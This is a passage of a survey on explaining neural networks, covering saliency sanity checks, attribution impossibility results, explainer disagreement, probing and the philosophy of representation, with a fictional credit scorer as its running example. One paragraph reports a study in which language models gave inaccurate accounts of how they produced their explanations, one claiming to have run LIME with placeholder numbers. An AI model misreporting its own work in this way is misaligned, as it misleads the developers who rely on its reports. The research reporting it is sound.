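Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of pictures may explain why a random network and a trained one get similar heatmaps. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a random network might respond to it too. The correct heatmaps for the two networks would then look alike, and their similarity could not be used to judge the explainer.

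Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network and a random one ought to produce different heatmaps. In one, they added a shape to some of the digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted the right object for each trained network, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. The evidence is mainly example pictures, but a few are enough to show that Guided Backprop depends on the weights. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explainer should depend on the model, but they suspect that most methods pass the test too easily for it to distinguish between them.

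In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that the test can also give bad explanations high scores. They proved that random noise scores almost perfectly, because two maps of unrelated noise have almost no structural similarity. Gradient maps tend to be noisy, which may partly explain why they score well.

They also show that a network with random weights at the top can still behave much like the original. If the lower layers do not respond to a smooth lake or a patch of grass, the layers above cannot either, so a faithful heatmap should leave those areas dark both before and after the weights are randomised. In ResNet-34, which has connections that skip layers, the scores for the 1,000 labels remained strongly correlated with the original scores after they randomised a layer, so an explanation that changed completely would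 have been wrong.

Binder and colleagues then compared explainers on 1,000 photographs by replacing the most relevant regions with blurred copies. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients, reversing the ranking from the randomisation test. Several of these researchers helped to develop LRP, so they had an interest in the result, but the proof about noise does not depend on it. Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test can show whether a heatmap responds to changes in the weights, but can't rank the methods that pass.

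Researchers still use the test, and sometimes conclude too much from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that a new image model's heatmaps changed when its weights were random, and concludes that they show what the model sees. The result isn't enough to support that conclusion, because heatmaps made of noise would also have passed the test.

The claim that Guided Backprop is independent of the model was therefore too strong. But its map of an ordinary photograph may look almost the same whether the network is trained or has random weights, so the map alone is poor evidence of what the network learned.

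### Why scores that add up can mislead

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves a more general limit. It concerns the use of relevance scores to find out how the model would respond if one feature changed somewhat, for example whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score.

The theorem applies to explainers that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. An explainer is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its features, it gives each feature the score that feature's effect would get alone. The baseline must also include some values outside the range of changes the person is asking about. The set of possible models must include any behaviour near the input, continued by straight segments farther away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

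Four single-input models can illustrate the idea of the proof. The input is 1 and the baseline is 0, so by completeness the score must equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0.

| Model | Near x = 1, raising x | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | Raises the output | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2x up to 0.5, then 1 | Changes nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3x up to 0.5, then 2 − x | Lowers the output | 0 | 1 | 1 |
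| 1 − x up to 0.5, then x | Raises the output | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first three models have the same score but respond to a higher x in three different ways. The first and last models behave identically near the input but have different scores. Changing a model's behaviour only near the baseline can give it any score without affecting its behaviour near the input. The argument extends to many features because a model may ignore all but one of them, and a complete and linear explainer must then assign that feature the entire difference in output between the input and the baseline.

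So no rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing. If a rule says whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature, its worst success rate on rising models and its worst on falling models add up to at most 100%, which a coin toss also achieves. Neither a positive score nor a score of zero reliably shows what changing the feature would do, so the misleading SHAP scores that Kumar, Létoffé and their colleagues found are examples of a general problem. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values close to zero as a sign that a condition for joining a trial had no effect on survival.

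This is a worst-case result, and training might produce models for which the scores are more informative. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested how well each method could predict whether raising a feature would raise the output on average, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The image test used individual pixels, but people usually read a heatmap by region, so the test may underestimate how useful heatmaps are.

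The theorem leaves several options open. If the model is linear, most explainers describe it correctly. The gradient is reliable for very small changes to a feature, and for larger ones the user can change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would reveal whether a model reacts to small changes in ten features, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, if its output can't change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. But a refused applicant who asks about her debt needs only a few runs, and the answer would be the kind of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested.

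### Explainers that disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explainers. Of these, 22 said they almost always ran several on the same prediction, and 21 said the results often disagreed. They counted it as a disagreement when the most important features, their order or their signs differed, but not when only the numbers did, because they knew that methods use different scales. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

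Krishna and colleagues measured how much explanation methods disagree by running LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on several models. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the seven features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally greater on German credit data, which has 20 features. It was severe for a news article classifier, where most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked large patches very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. But the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of a picture, had a correlation of 0.001.

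Some of these disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. For the refused applicant, income ranks first by the gradient (2.5, against −2 for debt), but debt ranks first by the gradient multiplied by the input (−1.2, against 1.0 for income). Both rankings are correct, because an extra unit of income would change the score more than an extra unit of debt, but she has more debt than income. Krishna and colleagues found the same division in the COMPAS data, where the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and the gradient multiplied by the input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two groups did not agree with each other.

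Practitioners had no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to students, researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. When KernelSHAP was one of two explanations that disagreed, participants chose it 66.7% of the time.

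*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the original model so that explainers agree more often. This might make the model simpler to explain, but agreement doesn't establish that the explanations are faithful, since two methods can be wrong in the same way.

### Tests with people

Another approach is to measure what people learn from an explanation. Participants see some of a model's outputs with explanations, then predict its outputs for new inputs. The explanation is good if they predict better than people who saw only the outputs. This test is close to Zerilli's standard, and it doesn't require anyone to know the correct heatmap.

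*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) reports that heatmaps let users spot biases in simple situations but did little to help them understand models in complex ones. One possible reason it gives is that a heatmap shows where a model found something but not what it found, a limitation that Achtibat and colleagues tried to overcome.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, cite a large study in which heatmaps helped people no more than similar pictures from the training data. Their own experiment tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody has mentioned. They added a visual cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to all the training pictures of one category, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. They counted a network as flawed if it assigned other pictures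 to that category more than 85% of the time when the cue was added.

When the picture contained a tag, the flawed network's heatmaps highlighted it, but a sound network's heatmaps often did too. In the dog-breed task, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag. The similarity was 0.71 for the flawed network and 0.76 for the sound one, which did not use the tag. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blurred background. As with the horse classifier, heatmaps of pictures without the tag could not highlight it.

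Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned some participants about possible shortcuts. Besides heatmaps, they tried TCAV, which measures how much a label depends on a concept the user chooses, and a method that lists the most influential training pictures. The table gives the median answers.

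| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only TCAV led people to reject the flawed model, and only if they had been warned. That is a fair summary, but the heatmaps did lower the flawed model's rating by a point without lowering the sound model's. A doubtful user might then test the model, although at a median rating of 3, few people would decide against using it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which proposes a way to compare different types of explainer on the same problem, argues more optimistically that some may detect unknown shortcuts.

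### Relevance scores and language models' own explanations

A language model can also write its own explanation, with almost no extra computation. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) compares such explanations with post-hoc relevance scores. The task was to decide whether two records, such as listings for a Nikon D850 camera and a Nikon D750, describe the same thing. The study used ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and the much smaller Llama 3.1-8B on ten datasets.

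For the self-explanations, each model was told to answer yes or no and to score the importance of every field or word. The post-hoc scores came from two explainers, LEMON and CERTA, which change the records and run the model again. LEMON is based on LIME, while CERTA copies in values from other records until the answer changes.

Teofili and colleagues then removed the highest-scoring features, in steps from 10% to 90%, and measured how well the model still matched records. A faster drop in performance means the scores are more faithful, so a smaller area under the performance curve is better. The area was consistently below 0.1 for the post-hoc scores and between 0.13 and 0.32 for the self-explanations. With two of the three ways of asking, Claude's self-explanations were also much less faithful when its answer was wrong, which is when a developer would most need them. The post-hoc scores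 were about equally faithful whether the answer was right or wrong.

The models' accounts of how they had produced their scores were no more reliable. None of the three had carried out a formal method. ChatGPT-5 usually reported that it had run LIME and gave the formula, but in several cases it called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb similar to LIME and reported that it had not run the full algorithm. Llama gave many different accounts.

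The comparison somewhat favours the post-hoc explainers, because both they and the test work by changing the input. It also covers only a narrow task, deciding whether two short records match. When a model writes an essay or a program, there is no single output to explain, and the relevant input may be thousands of words long. Even on the matching task, the post-hoc methods needed a lot of computation because they had to run the model many times. Teofili and colleagues reduced this by using self-explanations to choose which features to test. This hybrid was almost as faithful as the post-hoc methods and used between a tenth and a hundredth as many tokens.

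## What would make a node in a credit scorer stand for something

A relevance score can show that a node in the middle of a network affected an output, but not what the node stands for. Cappelen and Dever (2021) approach that problem in *Making AI Intelligible* through a thought experiment about a mortgage.

### Lucie's three questions

Lucie applies to her bank for a mortgage. She fills in her financial history and gives the bank access to her social media accounts. Within minutes and without any human involvement, the bank refuses her because an AI system called SmartCredit has given her a very poor credit score of 550.

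SmartCredit is a neural network with ten layers of 128 nodes and about 150,000 connections. It takes a list of roughly 100,000 whole numbers, one of which is Lucie's Twitter follower count, and outputs a number between 1 and 1,000. Its developers trained it on millions of old cases until its scores came close to those human credit assessors had given the same people.

The bank explains all this and lets Lucie watch the calculation run. She points to a node in the middle whose output is 13,483 and asks what that number has to do with her creditworthiness. The bank replies that no single node means anything, because only the network as a whole assesses her. She asks whether the problem was her low income, some late card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. The bank can find each of these in the input but can't tell her how they affected the score.

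Cappelen and Dever distinguish three questions that Lucie is asking:

- What does the output 550 mean?
- What makes it mean that?
- Which other meaningful considerations led to it?

The bank can readily say that 550 measures creditworthiness, but explaining what gives the number this meaning is harder. The label on the screen isn't enough. Cappelen and Dever imagine a program that detects skin cancer, but whose developer perversely makes it announce that the subject is guilty of murder whenever a mole is probably malignant. The program would still be a medical detector, so something other than the displayed words must determine what its output means.

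Knowing the considerations behind her score would probably help Lucie most. The explainers described so far could show part of this, for instance that her late payments lowered the score more than anything else. They would not show whether anything inside SmartCredit stands for late payments, or for something broader such as being unreliable.

The law gives someone like Lucie a right to part of an answer. Under the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling in the case of the Austrian phone customer (C-203/22), the bank's diagram and running calculation would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result. The bank could find this out by changing Lucie's inputs and running SmartCredit again, so it could comply without knowing what any of the nodes stand for.

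### Vehicles, contents and fluffy rugs

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the thing that represents, such as a word on a page, a node or a pattern of activity across many nodes. The content is what the vehicle represents, such as late payments. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* points out that AI researchers use the word "feature" for both, sometimes meaning a part of the network and sometimes a property of the input, such as fur. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, add that the distinction also separates research on what a model represents from research on which parts of the model represent it.

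The number 13,483 is one state of a representational vehicle, the node. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) argues that a single activation carries information only as one of a range of possible activations. If Lucie's node produced 13,483 for every applicant, the number would carry no information about her. To interpret it, she would have to find out how the node's output varies across applicants.

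Suppose a node in a credit scorer has a high output for people who have paid late. This doesn't establish that the node stands for late payments, because the same record of firing can fit more than one account of what a node represents. For example, a node in an image classifier might fire for every dog and every fluffy rug. It may represent dogs and fire for rugs by mistake, or it may represent fluffy things and have made no mistakes.

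This is called the disjunction problem, because the disjunction "dog or fluffy rug" describes exactly when the node fires. If a node stood for whatever made it fire, it could never be wrong, since anything that set it off would be part of what it stood for. Testing the node on more pictures would lengthen the list of things that make it fire, but would not reveal which of them are errors.

The problem also arises in ordinary research. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) discusses TCAV, which uses example pictures to find the direction in a network's activations that corresponds to a concept. If basketballs are the only orange objects in the examples, the direction may stand for "basketball" or for "orange". Cappelen and Dever describe a stop sign detector that a few pieces of coloured tape can fool. This is an error only if the detector's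 output is about stop signs. The detector may instead be responding to some complicated property of photographs that most of the stop signs in its training data happened to share, in which case it responded correctly to the taped sign.

What Lucie's node represents could determine whether she gets a mortgage. Suppose the node also gives high outputs for people who have moved house several times, and she has moved often but always paid on time. If it represents late payments, SmartCredit is wrong about her payment history, and she can ask the bank to correct it. If it represents an unsettled life, there may be no factual error, and she would have to argue that the bank shouldn't count moving house against her.

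### Information, function and history

Informational accounts of content begin with relations like the one between smoke and fire. Smoke carries information about fire because anyone who sees smoke has better reason to expect a fire. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures this with mutual information:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, which measures how uncertain its value is. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y.

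Suppose 50 of 100 applicants have paid late, and Lucie's node has a high output for 40 of them and for 10 of the other 50. Without the node's output, the uncertainty about whether an applicant has paid late is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. An observer who knows the output can guess correctly 80% of the time, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.72 bits. The node therefore carries 0.28 bits of information about late payments.

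Carrying information isn't enough for representation. The node carries information about everything that correlates with late payment, perhaps including income, age and taste in films. Yetman notes that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available where it was printed, but it doesn't represent the ink. Mutual information is also symmetrical, so late payments carry the same 0.28 bits about the node, but nobody would say that they represent it.

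*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that in the philosopher Fred Dretske's stricter sense of information, a state carries the information that something is true only if it is true. So when the node has a high output for someone who has always paid on time, it doesn't carry the information that she paid late. If representing meant carrying information in this sense, misrepresentation would be impossible. Dretske allowed for misrepresentation by saying that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, since a thing can fail to perform its function.

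Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea developed accounts of this kind. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive, and a heart that fails to pump still has that function. In a neural network, training can play the role of natural selection. If training strengthened the dog node's connections because they helped the classifier label dogs, the node represents dogs and misrepresents any rug that activates it.

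But functional accounts can conflict in such a case. Harding notes that Millikan emphasises the part of a system that uses a representation, while Neander emphasises the part that produces it. The layers above the dog node use it to label dogs, so Millikan's emphasis suggests that its content is "dog". The layers below it respond to a fluffy texture and work normally even when the picture shows a rug, so Neander's emphasis suggests that its content is "fluffy".

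On Shea's account, as Harding summarises it, a state represents a property if it correlates with that property and the correlation helps to explain how the system performs a task that selection or learning has stabilised. Suppose that training strengthened the connections of Lucie's node because the old assessors had marked down late payers. An output of 13,483 would then mean that she has paid late, and it would be false if she hasn't. By the same reasoning, the function of the score of 550 may be to predict an assessor's opinion, because training rewarded SmartCredit for agreeing with the assessors whether or not they had judged people well. If so, the bank is slightly wrong to say that the score measures creditworthiness.

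Cappelen and Dever defend externalism, the view that content depends on facts outside the system, such as its history, its surroundings and how people use it. They contrast SmartCredit with a short program that tries to divide 5,009 by every whole number from 2 to 5,008, finds no divisor and reports that 5,009 is prime. A reader can see from the program's code why its report is about prime numbers, but can't read SmartCredit's weights in this way. They think it is a mistake to try, and compare it to looking for the value of a banknote in its molecules.

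Externalists say the same about people. Two people whose brains are organised identically have beliefs about different liquids if one grew up surrounded by water and the other by a different clear liquid. SmartCredit's scores are about credit because its developers trained it on credit files and banks use the results as credit scores. Trained on other data, the same network could have predicted political affiliation or favourite films. Cappelen and Dever accept that existing theories need some adjustment because philosophers designed them for people. In Saul Kripke's theory of names, for example, speakers have to intend to use a name for the same thing as the people they learned it from, and a credit scorer presumably has no intentions.

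Externalism gives a clearer answer about the 550 than about the 13,483. The output was trained on assessors' scores, and the bank reads it as a score. The node in the middle had no target of its own in training, and only Lucie has tried to read it. Cappelen and Dever say they concentrate on whether outputs have content.

### Is there any point in inspecting nodes?

If content depends on history and use, examining a node may not reveal what it means. Cappelen and Dever come close to saying this when they write that AI content can't be found in a system's internal computation, and that attempts to make AI explainable by investigating that computation will fail. Like Zerilli, they point out that people explain their decisions without anyone reading their brains.

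Cappelen and Dever point out that a microscope can't reveal what makes banknotes valuable. But a clerk who suspects a forgery still examines the paper. Similarly, SmartCredit's history might explain why something inside it could stand for late payments, but someone would have to examine the network to find out which node or pattern does, if any. This is compatible with Cappelen and Dever's more careful statement of externalism, which allows internal states to help determine content.

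History also leaves some differences between networks unexplained. Cappelen and Dever mention that two systems trained on the same data can respond to different properties and then classify new cases differently. Two copies of SmartCredit could have the same training data and be used by the bank in the same way, even if one relied on late payments and the other on addresses. Only tests on the networks themselves would tell them apart. Cappelen and Dever also concede that their theory doesn't give Lucie a justification of her score. It explains how SmartCredit could mean that she is a high risk, but not what led to that result.

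Williams and colleagues argue that researchers need to study a network's internal parts and its behaviour together. Different algorithms can produce the same outputs, so researchers can't tell from behaviour alone which one a network uses. They also can't tell what an internal part does without observing how it affects the outputs. Internal structure matters even more on some theories of content, such as conceptual role semantics, which Harding mentions. This theory holds that a state's content depends on its role within the system, so the connections to and from Lucie's node would help determine what the node means.

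If SmartCredit had only memorised its old cases and looked up the nearest answer, its nodes might not stand for anything. Yetman argues that at least some networks are unlikely to work this way. In one experiment he describes, researchers trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules. They removed a quarter of the possible games from the training data, but when they tested the model on the full range of games, 99.98% of its moves were still legal. A table of memorised games could not have covered the missing ones. Yetman considers representations the best remaining explanation, although he doesn't think success on unfamiliar inputs proves that a model has them.

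Researchers may not need an agreed definition of representation. Richmond argues this for neuroscience in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*. Someone who found an unfamiliar computer on a beach would probably try treating its electrical signals as 1s and 0s and its circuits as logical operations. They could then form and test hypotheses about which parts affect which others, whether or not the signals "really" represent numbers. Historians of science study the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for astronomical calculations, in much the same way. When they debate what one of its parts represents, they are also debating which mathematical function describes how the part moves.

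Richmond's approach suits a developer who wants to repair SmartCredit. It is less useful to Lucie if she wants to prove that the network made a mistake about her, because she needs to know what the node is supposed to represent.

### Three conditions and how to test them

Harding proposes three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. She presents them as conditions that philosophers with different theories could accept, not as a complete definition. The table shows how they apply to the question of whether SmartCredit represents late payments.

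| Condition | Experiment | Result that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Information: the activations carry information about the property | Train a separate classifier to predict the property from the activations, then test it on new cases | It can tell which new applicants have paid late |
| Use: the rest of the system uses this information to perform its task | Remove the information from the activations and leave everything else as it was | Scores get worse for applicants whose payment record matters, and stay the same for others |
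| Misrepresentation: the activations can be wrong about the property | Take a case that the system got wrong and change the activations to match the truth | Someone with an unfairly low score, who never paid late, gets a better one |

Use requires the output to get worse in the expected way. Harding discusses a language model that predicts the next word after "the man with the children". Before the experiment, it gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the researchers remove the information about whether the subject is singular or plural, both probabilities should move towards 50%. If the model switched to "was" and "were" but still strongly preferred the singular, the researchers would have damaged something else.

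Her example for Misrepresentation is the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", which a model wrongly judges to be ungrammatical, possibly because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, researchers would change the activations to indicate a noun and check whether the model became more likely to accept the sentence.

Harding describes these experiments as ideals that real ones can only approach. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers use the activations, so researchers have to remove the information in every form those layers could plausibly use. They also can't check that every other property has stayed the same. If late payers in the training data nearly always had low incomes, it might be impossible to remove information about late payment without also removing information about income, or the reverse. Harding accepts that there may then be no fact about which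 of the two the activations represent.

If a classifier labels a rug "dog", switching off the dog node may correct the label. The node may have wrongly indicated a dog, or it may have correctly indicated something fluffy that later layers misclassified. Switching off a single node can't show which happened, because it removes both kinds of information at once. With a pattern across many nodes, researchers might be able to change what the pattern indicates about dogs without changing what it indicates about fluffiness.

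The experiments also need a standard for what counts as a better output. Harding takes the system's task as given. The label "dog" on a picture of a rug is an error because people built the classifier to name objects, and 550 is an error if SmartCredit's task is to predict repayment and Lucie would have repaid. Facts about training and use, which externalists emphasise, therefore help determine the result of a test on the inside of the network.

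Yetman accepts conditions close to Information and Use but rejects Misrepresentation. He argues that the accuracy of a representation doesn't by itself explain success or failure. A driver who holds an accurate map of Toronto upside down will get lost, while one who only uses the highways can succeed with a map that gets every other street wrong. These examples show that errors in behaviour are a poor guide to errors in representation, which casts some doubt on Harding's experiment. They are weaker evidence against Misrepresentation, which requires only that a representation could be wrong. The second driver's map is wrong even if the driver never notices. Without a condition like this, it is hard to see how "dog" could be a better description of the node than "dog or fluffy rug".

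### Why a successful probe is not enough

The separate classifier in Harding's test for Information is called a probe. As *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes, researchers usually run a trained model on many inputs, record its activations, and train the probe to predict some property from them. If the probe does well, they often say that the model has learned the property, but the probe may pick up information that the model never uses.

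The loan network from the first section provides an example. When both nodes are active, A + B equals income plus debt, because the other terms cancel:

(2 × income − debt + residence) + (−income + 2 × debt − residence) = income + debt

A probe could therefore read the total of an applicant's income and debt from the two activations without error. For the refused applicant, it would give 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0. If a researcher then raises A by 0.1 and B by 0.2, the probe's output rises to 1.3, but the applicant's score, A − 0.5 × B, stays at 0.1. The network's output doesn't depend on the total, even though a probe can decode it perfectly.

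Probes can also mislead when two properties often occur together. Many words are almost always nouns or almost always verbs, so a probe that seems to find grammatical categories in a language model may only be recognising words. Results from different probes are also hard to compare. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained probes on wav2vec2, a model that processes recorded speech. At the best layer for each task, the probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. These figures don't show that the speaker's identity influences the activations more, because identifying the speaker may be an easier task.

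Shen and colleagues therefore reversed the procedure with an "encoding probe", which predicts the activations from known properties, including the acoustics of the recording, the speech sounds, the speaker, the grammar and the words. They then leave out one group of properties at a time and measure how much less of the variation in the activations the probe explains. In the basic version of wav2vec2, leaving out the speaker mattered less than leaving out the speech sounds, although an ordinary probe had decoded the speaker more easily. In a version trained further to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds from the top layers, but the sounds contributed almost nothing to the activations there.

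The encoding probe also gave a clearer result for grammar. Words contributed more than grammar to predicting the activations of the language model BERT, but leaving out grammar made the prediction worse even when the words were included. BERT's activations therefore seem to reflect grammar as well as individual words. A similar analysis of SmartCredit could show whether late payments affect its activations beyond what income explains.

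This is a better test of Information, but it doesn't test Use. Shen and colleagues say their method is observational and can't establish what causes a model's outputs. A property that accounts for very little of the variation in the activations could still determine the score. They also warn that the ranking depends partly on how much detail each group of properties contains.

### Single nodes or patterns

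Lucie asked about one node, and much of the research on image classifiers has also focused on single nodes. Freiesleben argues that networks probably learn some human concepts but don't store them in individual nodes. He sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part has to be active when the concept applies, and removing or changing the part has to remove or change the concept's effect on the model's predictions. These conditions resemble Harding's Information and Use.

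In Freiesleben's view, the evidence for single nodes fails both tests. Nodes named after a concept often match it only loosely, and removing them usually does little harm to the classifier. Researchers have also relied on computer-generated pictures that activate a node as strongly as possible, but these pictures change with the generating program's settings, and people tend to see familiar objects in them. Freiesleben adds that networks don't need specialised nodes to perform well. In experiments by Leavitt and Morcos, discouraging nodes from specialising in particular classes could improve a network's performance, while encouraging specialisation made it worse.

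A node may also respond to something people have no concept for. Freiesleben cites a study in which buying a bird could make someone eligible for a loan. People with more pets may be more likely to repay, but getting another pet doesn't make anyone more creditworthy. If SmartCredit combined thousands of such correlations, an accurate description of Lucie's node might be too long to help her.

Freiesleben warns that explanations based on the assumption that units represent human concepts will be wrong if the units don't, and he names the channel heatmaps of Achtibat and colleagues as a method that relies on this assumption. His evidence comes mostly from image classifiers trained on labelled pictures, and he thinks models that generate images or text are more likely to represent concepts. He says he would change his mind if a network had individual units that were active for human concepts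 and could no longer use those concepts once the units were removed.

If he is right, the bank's answer to Lucie was partly correct, since the number 13,483 may well mean nothing by itself. But a pattern across several nodes could still meet all of Harding's conditions, so it doesn't follow that only the network as a whole means anything.

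## How the units of an image classifier were given names

The "cat neuron" is a well-known early example of a named node. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) found it in a network trained without labels, which they described in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. They trained the network for three days on 1,000 machines, using 10 million stills, each from a different YouTube video. The network learned to rebuild each picture from its activations, with a penalty for having many nodes active at once.

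To look for a cat detector, the researchers collected 10,000 pictures of cat faces and 18,409 other pictures. For each node, they tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activation, counted a picture as a cat if it activated the node above the threshold, and kept the most accurate threshold. The best node, the "cat neuron", was right for 74.8% of the pictures and made about 7,200 mistakes. Always answering "no cat" would be right for 64.8% and make 10,000 mistakes.

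Choosing the best of many nodes and thresholds on the test pictures inflates the result. But the same search in the network before training gave only 66.0%, so most of the improvement came from training. The cat neuron recognised cats better than any other node in the network, but it was not a reliable cat detector. The best node for human faces did better, at 81.7%. That figure dropped to 72.5% when Le and colleagues retrained the network without the pictures in which a face detector found a face.

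### Two ways of reading a node

This search works only if the researcher already has a concept in mind. Two other methods start from the node. The simpler one is to run a large collection of pictures through the network and show a person the ones that activate the node most. For the face neuron, Le and colleagues displayed the top 48.

The other method, activation maximisation, creates a picture instead of looking for one. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, credit it to Erhan and colleagues, who introduced it in 2009. In the version that Le and colleagues used, a program looks for:

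x* = arg max f(x), subject to ‖x‖ = 1

Here f(x) is the node's activation for picture x, and ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Without a limit like the one on ‖x‖, the program could often raise the activation just by making the pixels more extreme. The program typically starts from random noise, computes the gradient of the activation with respect to every pixel, changes the pixels slightly along the gradient and repeats. The network's weights stay the same. Google's pictures of dumbbells with arms attached came from this kind of procedure.

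Node B in the loan network computes −1 × income + 2 × debt − 1 × residence. If each input must stay between 0 and 1, activation maximisation produces an applicant with no income, a debt of 1 and a residence of 0, for whom B is 2. The first method would return the real applicants with the highest values of B, who might all have some income.

Le and colleagues note that the top pictures may have something in common by chance, and that the program may stop at a picture that no small change can improve, although a better one exists. The created pictures can also be hard to interpret. *"I know it when I see it"* (2017) cites Olah and colleagues' observation that many of them are "strange mixtures of ideas", which suggests that single nodes may not be the right things to name.

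### Naming units by counting pixels

With both methods, a person has to look at the pictures and think of a name. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this step. Their units are channels, so each unit produces a map of activations. The algorithm has six steps:

1. Take a collection of pictures in which the pixels have labels. Bau and colleagues assembled one called Broden, with 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes.
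2. Run the network on every picture and record the unit's activation map.
3. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection.
4. Enlarge each map to the size of its picture and mark the pixels above the threshold.
5. Compare the marked pixels with the pixels that show each concept.
6. Name the unit after the concept with the highest score, if that score is above 0.04.

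The score is the intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

M is the set of marked pixels in a picture, and L is the set of pixels labelled with the concept. The numerator is the number of pixels in both sets, and the denominator is the number in at least one, each summed over the pictures.

Suppose a unit exceeds its threshold in only three pictures, and no other picture shows a dog or a rug:

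| Picture | Marked pixels | Dog pixels | Marked and dog | Rug pixels | Marked and rug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 40 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog on a rug | 50 | 80 | 40 | 200 | 10 |
| Rug alone | 30 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 30 |
| Total | 120 | 140 | 70 | 500 | 40 |

The score for "dog" is 70 / (120 + 140 − 70) = 0.37, and the score for "rug" is 40 / (120 + 500 − 40) = 0.07. Both are above 0.04, so the unit gets the name with the higher score, "dog", although a third of its marked pixels are on rugs. The algorithm doesn't determine whether the unit responds to rugs by mistake or represents fluffy things. It could name the unit "fluffy" only if that were one of the labels, and Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit gets a low score if its concept is missing from Broden.

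The cut-off is low. If a unit and a concept each cover 100 pixels, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough to name the unit after the concept. For a concept that covers little of the collection, that is still far more overlap than expected by chance, and Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of named units but not the ranking of the networks. Their project page shows 30 units that respond to houses, dogs, trains, plants or aeroplanes. Their scores range from 0.058 to 0.293, so even the units chosen as examples match their names only loosely. One unit in GoogLeNet responded to both horses and dogs, and another to both white ovals and jets.

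Bau and colleagues checked the names on AlexNet, an image network with five convolutional layers, trained to recognise places. People had already described its units after looking at the patches that activated them most, and a unit counted as interpretable if other people agreed with the description. New raters then saw 15 pictures with the most active patches highlighted and said whether a name fitted most of the patches.

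| Layer | Interpretable units | Automatic names accepted | Human names accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 37% | 82% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 56% | 76% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 54% | 83% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 59% | 82% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 71% | 91% |

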